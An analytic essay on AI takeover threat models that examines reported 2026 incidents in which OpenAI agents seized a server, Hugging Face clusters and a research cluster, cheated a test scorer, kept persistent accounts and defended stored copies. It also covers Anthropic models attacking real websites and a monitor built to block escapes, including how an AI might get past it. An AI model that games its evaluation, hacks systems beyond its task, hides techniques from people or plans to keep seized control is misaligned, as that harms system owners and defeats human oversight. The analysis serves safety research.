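The newer model is much better at breaking into systems but hardly better at staying hidden once inside. Defenders will respond sooner to an intruder that can't hide, which suggests that skill at seizing systems is growing faster than skill at keeping them. The evidence is thin, though, because the detection tasks are part of a set of only 22 challenges in three areas, and a few lucky or unlucky results could conceal real progress. Hiding is also only one way to keep control. An AI running a country's payments could not hide, so it would need to withstand opponents who knew where it was.

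The tests of whole attacks are more relevant to that, because they require a model to adapt and to recover when something goes wrong. An AI that relies on reacting to each threat needs this ability, at least for threats that give it enough time to respond. GPT-6 Astra did more than twice as well as its predecessor on these tests.

Some researchers have begun to set AI attackers against AI defenders on simulated networks. To test whether an attacker can keep control, they could start with it already in control and give the defenders several weeks to remove it. They would also have to let the defenders act outside the network, such as by moving the company's work to new machines.

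### Three gains and how they ended

OpenAI's agents gained control of important systems three times in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI has described how each episode ended.

| What the agents controlled | For how long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| A software server inside OpenAI, from June 26 | 9 days | The agents' own traffic crashed the server, and staff investigated |
| Machines at Hugging Face, from July 11 | 2 days | Hugging Face cut off their access |
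| An OpenAI research cluster, from July 19 | about 1 day | OpenAI removed their accounts and began rebuilding |

The agents kept the software server longest because nobody made a serious effort to remove them. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, the day after they gained administrator access. The staff on call traced the activity to a test of hacking ability and advised that it didn't need to stop. The agents had taken some steps to keep their access, since they had created a lasting user account and could run their own commands on the server. But they used the server so heavily that it became unavailable on July 4. When staff investigated the next day, they found the unauthorised account, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

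An agent that wanted to keep the server for a month would have had good reason to use it less. But the outage could have happened without any single agent causing it, because a thousand agents that each send a reasonable number of requests can together crash a server. Preventing that requires the agents to notice their combined effect and agree to limit it.

At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible. OpenAI could have stopped them at the source, but because it did not know they were its own, Hugging Face had to drive them out alone.

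The attack was already weakening before Hugging Face stopped it. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why but suspects that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face cut off only the remaining agents, a day later, so its success is weak evidence about how it would have fared against all 700.

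On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in storage. They used these to give themselves administrator access again, and other agents broke out into the surrounding cluster. Early on July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI later stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

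The third episode shows how control can lapse and later return. The later agents could use the key whether or not the earlier ones had meant to leave it for them. To end an AI's control permanently, people would have to find everything it left behind, as well as every copy still running.

The agents held these three systems for a total of about 12 days before losing them all, an average of one loss for every four days of control. If the chance of losing a system stayed at 25% a day, they would have about 1 chance in 5,600 of keeping one for a month. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, and OpenAI was an unusual opponent because it could switch off the agents themselves. The figure may also understate their chances, because it leaves out any systems that agents controlled without people finding out.

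### Whether the agents expected a response

When Hugging Face locked them out, several of the remaining agents did not recognise it as a counterattack. One got an error message, decided that the service was probably overloaded, and chose to wait for it to recover. Another found that a stolen credential no longer worked and told the others that this approach was no longer viable. These agents noticed that they had lost access but, in the reasoning METR quotes, did not ask who had removed it or what that person would do next.

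METR looked for signs that the agents were trying to avoid detection. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but usually only when a check would block their next move. METR calls these efforts "fairly myopic". The agents very rarely thought about hiding from people. In one exception, an agent considered keeping a technique to itself so that a rush of other agents wouldn't prompt someone to fix the flaw. This shows strategic foresight on a small scale, since the agent considered giving up help now to prevent a response later.

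However, the agents mostly wanted information about the scorer and weren't trying to keep control of Hugging Face. The agent that had organised much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to the programs it had to attack, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. With nothing useful there, the agents had no reason to defend their access. The incident is therefore better evidence of what these agents cared about than of how well they could have defended something they wanted to keep.

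The agents did defend some of their work. Many of their tasks were impossible, so they built easier versions of the programs they had to attack and stored them on the shared server, where the test might load them instead. Two agents agreed to watch each other's stored copies and automatically restore any that disappeared, so that the copies would last even if one agent crashed. In another team, the agent responsible for a stored copy went silent and the copy vanished. A teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the copy from a backup. The missing agent thanked the teammate when it returned.

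This is competent upkeep, and it required the agents to prepare for failures. But they were preparing for crashes and missing teammates over a few hours or days, and nobody was trying to defeat their precautions.

The investigators could also have missed more sophisticated planning, perhaps by a few agents that looked further ahead. They examined only the period up to July 13, before agents took over OpenAI's own cluster. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though agents running on the same model had joined the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* also objected that OpenAI had set the scope and could remove material from the published report. METR says OpenAI's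 cuts didn't affect its conclusions, except where noted.

### Predicting when the machines would restart

The July agents also made many predictions, some of which METR could check. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated workspace on a larger machine. Containers sometimes crashed and restarted from an earlier state, which erased the agent's recent memory. The agents wanted to know what caused the crashes, and they hoped a restart might load one of their easier programs or delete the record of their cheating.

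One agent volunteered to trigger a restart in its own container and never came back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment. Agents then guessed that restarts happened when a container ran out of memory, but soon found restarts in containers that hadn't. After a wave of restarts on July 9, one agent wrongly predicted the time of the next wave from very little evidence and told others to prepare for it. After two larger waves, another agent assumed that the next would follow at the same interval and persuaded others to hurry their work, but that wave came much later.

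The agents got better results when they collected data instead of guessing. One built a system that posted regular signals to the message board, so that a missing signal would show exactly when its container had restarted. METR's impression is that this revealed a minor detail of how the restarts worked.

The agents were overconfident forecasters, but they quickly tested their ideas and dropped most of the bad ones. That works well when mistakes do little harm. A false prediction about a restart might make an agent fail its task, but an AI that misjudged a rival force could lose everything it held. The restarts also weren't meant to deceive the agents, whereas human opponents could stage events to mislead an AI if they knew it drew strong conclusions from two or three of them.

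### What the agents gave up for one another

Some of the July agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their chances on their own tasks but would produce information for the others. This counts against one of the main reasons to doubt that many copies could hold power without foresight, which was that copies that care only about their own work should be unwilling to make sacrifices for the group.

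For example, agents normally couldn't learn how the scorer worked, because an agent's run ended as soon as it submitted an answer. But they found they could leave behind a program that would message the board when the scorer ran. An agent that did this would never see the result, and it might fail its task if the program malfunctioned. The agent coordinating this work assigned others to find volunteers, preferably ones that had nearly used up their computing budgets. METR quotes one volunteer that still had a very large budget and wondered whether it was throwing away its chance. The others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed.

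The agents that made these sacrifices often had little to lose. That volunteer, like many others, believed the scorer would fail it anyway because it had already seen the answer. The agent that came up with the idea of leaving a program behind had a better chance of passing, and it removed its own program shortly before submitting because it put the risk to its task at 10% or more and expected little benefit. OpenAI had also trained the main research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, so other models may be less willing to help.

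Still, the agents' behaviour weakens the claim that every copy must care about the distant future. A copy might set aside its current work to deal with a threat two years away just because another copy asks it to. The group would then need only a few far-sighted coordinators. In July, a single agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and the agents it chose often passed work on to others. But the work it coordinated would produce results within days, and nobody has seen agents keep cooperating this way for a year.

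The agents also made rules for working together when problems arose. On the morning of July 13, one agent accidentally posted a message under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Within about an hour, agents were using digital signatures to prove who had written important messages, and at least 19 had adopted them by the end of the day. This supports the view that a group can react to threats as they appear, without having planned for them. The rules didn't always work, though. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

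### Agents that believed they were in a simulation

Anthropic's models have also attacked real systems. The company searched 481 million transcripts and found that four models had reached the internet during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model uploaded a harmful package to a public software library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

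A model that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to expect an angry website owner or a police investigation, so these incidents reveal little about whether it could anticipate them. They do show that an AI can attack a real target without considering the consequences, which is how an opportunistic takeover might begin.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported further cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who complained that the incident had taken two months to be detected and reported. Claude gained no power it could have kept, but a similar delay would give an AI that had gained power more time before anyone responded.

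Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor intended to speed up the company's response. It looks for models trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. If the monitor worked, an AI that depends on reacting to threats would have no time to react. To get past it, the AI would need to have predicted the monitor or happen to do something the monitor didn't recognise.

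### A thousand plans at once

The idea of a long-range plan may be too human to apply to AI systems. In an online discussion of how an AI takeover might look, one commenter compared AI systems to chess programs. The commenter had heard that human players tend to choose a line of attack and stick to it, while programs seem to change their plans with every move. The commenter argued that people need a simple strategy because many of them have to coordinate around it, but an AI has far more working memory, so its plan "could be 1000 plans at once".

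A participant replying in the same discussion questioned whether planning would take AI agents so little effort. They suggested that present agents are particularly weak at medium-term planning and at recovering when plans go wrong, so the first agents able to pose a serious danger might plan less than people do. Another participant imagined a much stronger AI with a separate plan for each country. If it took over one country, it could build hidden data centres there and use them to help take over the rest. But this participant expected weaker AIs to make the first attempts because they will exist first.

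The July agents had some of both. Hundreds of them worked in parallel on ways to replace the programs they had to attack, alter their own records, or interfere with the scorer. When one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of the group taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. The agents could exploit an opening far more quickly than a human organisation that had to meet before acting.

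METR recounts that the AI systems had a working way to cheat within four hours. Almost all their later plans depended on the same false belief about the scorer, so having many plans didn't protect them from that mistake.

Constantly changing plans also suits chess better than holding power. A chess program can abandon an attack without breaking a promise, and the position on the board contains nearly everything it needs to choose its next move. If an AI that controls a payment system abandons a half-built power station, it loses most of what it has spent. If it keeps changing its deal with the central bank, the bank will stop making deals with it. The commenter's thousand plans would be most useful for finding an opportunity, and less useful for anything that takes years of consistent behaviour.

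### Whether skill at holding power will catch up

The July agents could break into well-protected systems but kept them for only days. AI systems may not have this limitation for long. Suppose, for illustration, that holding a payment system for a year requires the ability to do tasks 16 times as long as those needed to seize it. Sixteen is four doublings, so if the length of tasks AI systems can do doubles every four months, they would be able to hold the system 16 months after they could first seize it. More capable systems would then soon replace any AI that could seize power but not plan how to keep it. This calculation assumes that the ability to hold power grows as fast as the ability to finish long tasks.

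An AI's ability to keep power may well grow more slowly than its ability to seize it. An AI learning to hack finds out within minutes or hours whether an attack worked, so it can practise millions of times. An AI learning to keep control of something for five years has to wait five years for a result. Barak and Edelman expected this problem to hold back long-range planning in general. Simulations could speed up the practice, but only if the simulated opponents respond as real governments and companies would. GPT-6 Astra improved greatly at breaking in but hardly at all at avoiding detection. That is consistent with slower growth, although it is only one comparison.

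However, AI systems may learn part of the skill from ordinary work. Companies want AI that can protect their networks, which means noticing intruders, repairing damage and staying in control for years. An AI that had seized a network could use the same skills against the network's rightful owners. They would help it much less against people who built a second payment system, or against allies who no longer trusted it.

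Neither trend measures whether AI systems will want to keep power. The July agents' concerns extended about as far as their tests did, the longest of which lasted several days. If companies give agents projects that last for months and judge them on the final results, the agents will have more reason to care about what happens months from now. Companies would be extending the agents' horizons because longer horizons are useful.

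In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the July attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If later agents plan further ahead, similar incidents could become rarer even as the danger grows, because an agent that expects to lose what it seizes has a reason to wait.
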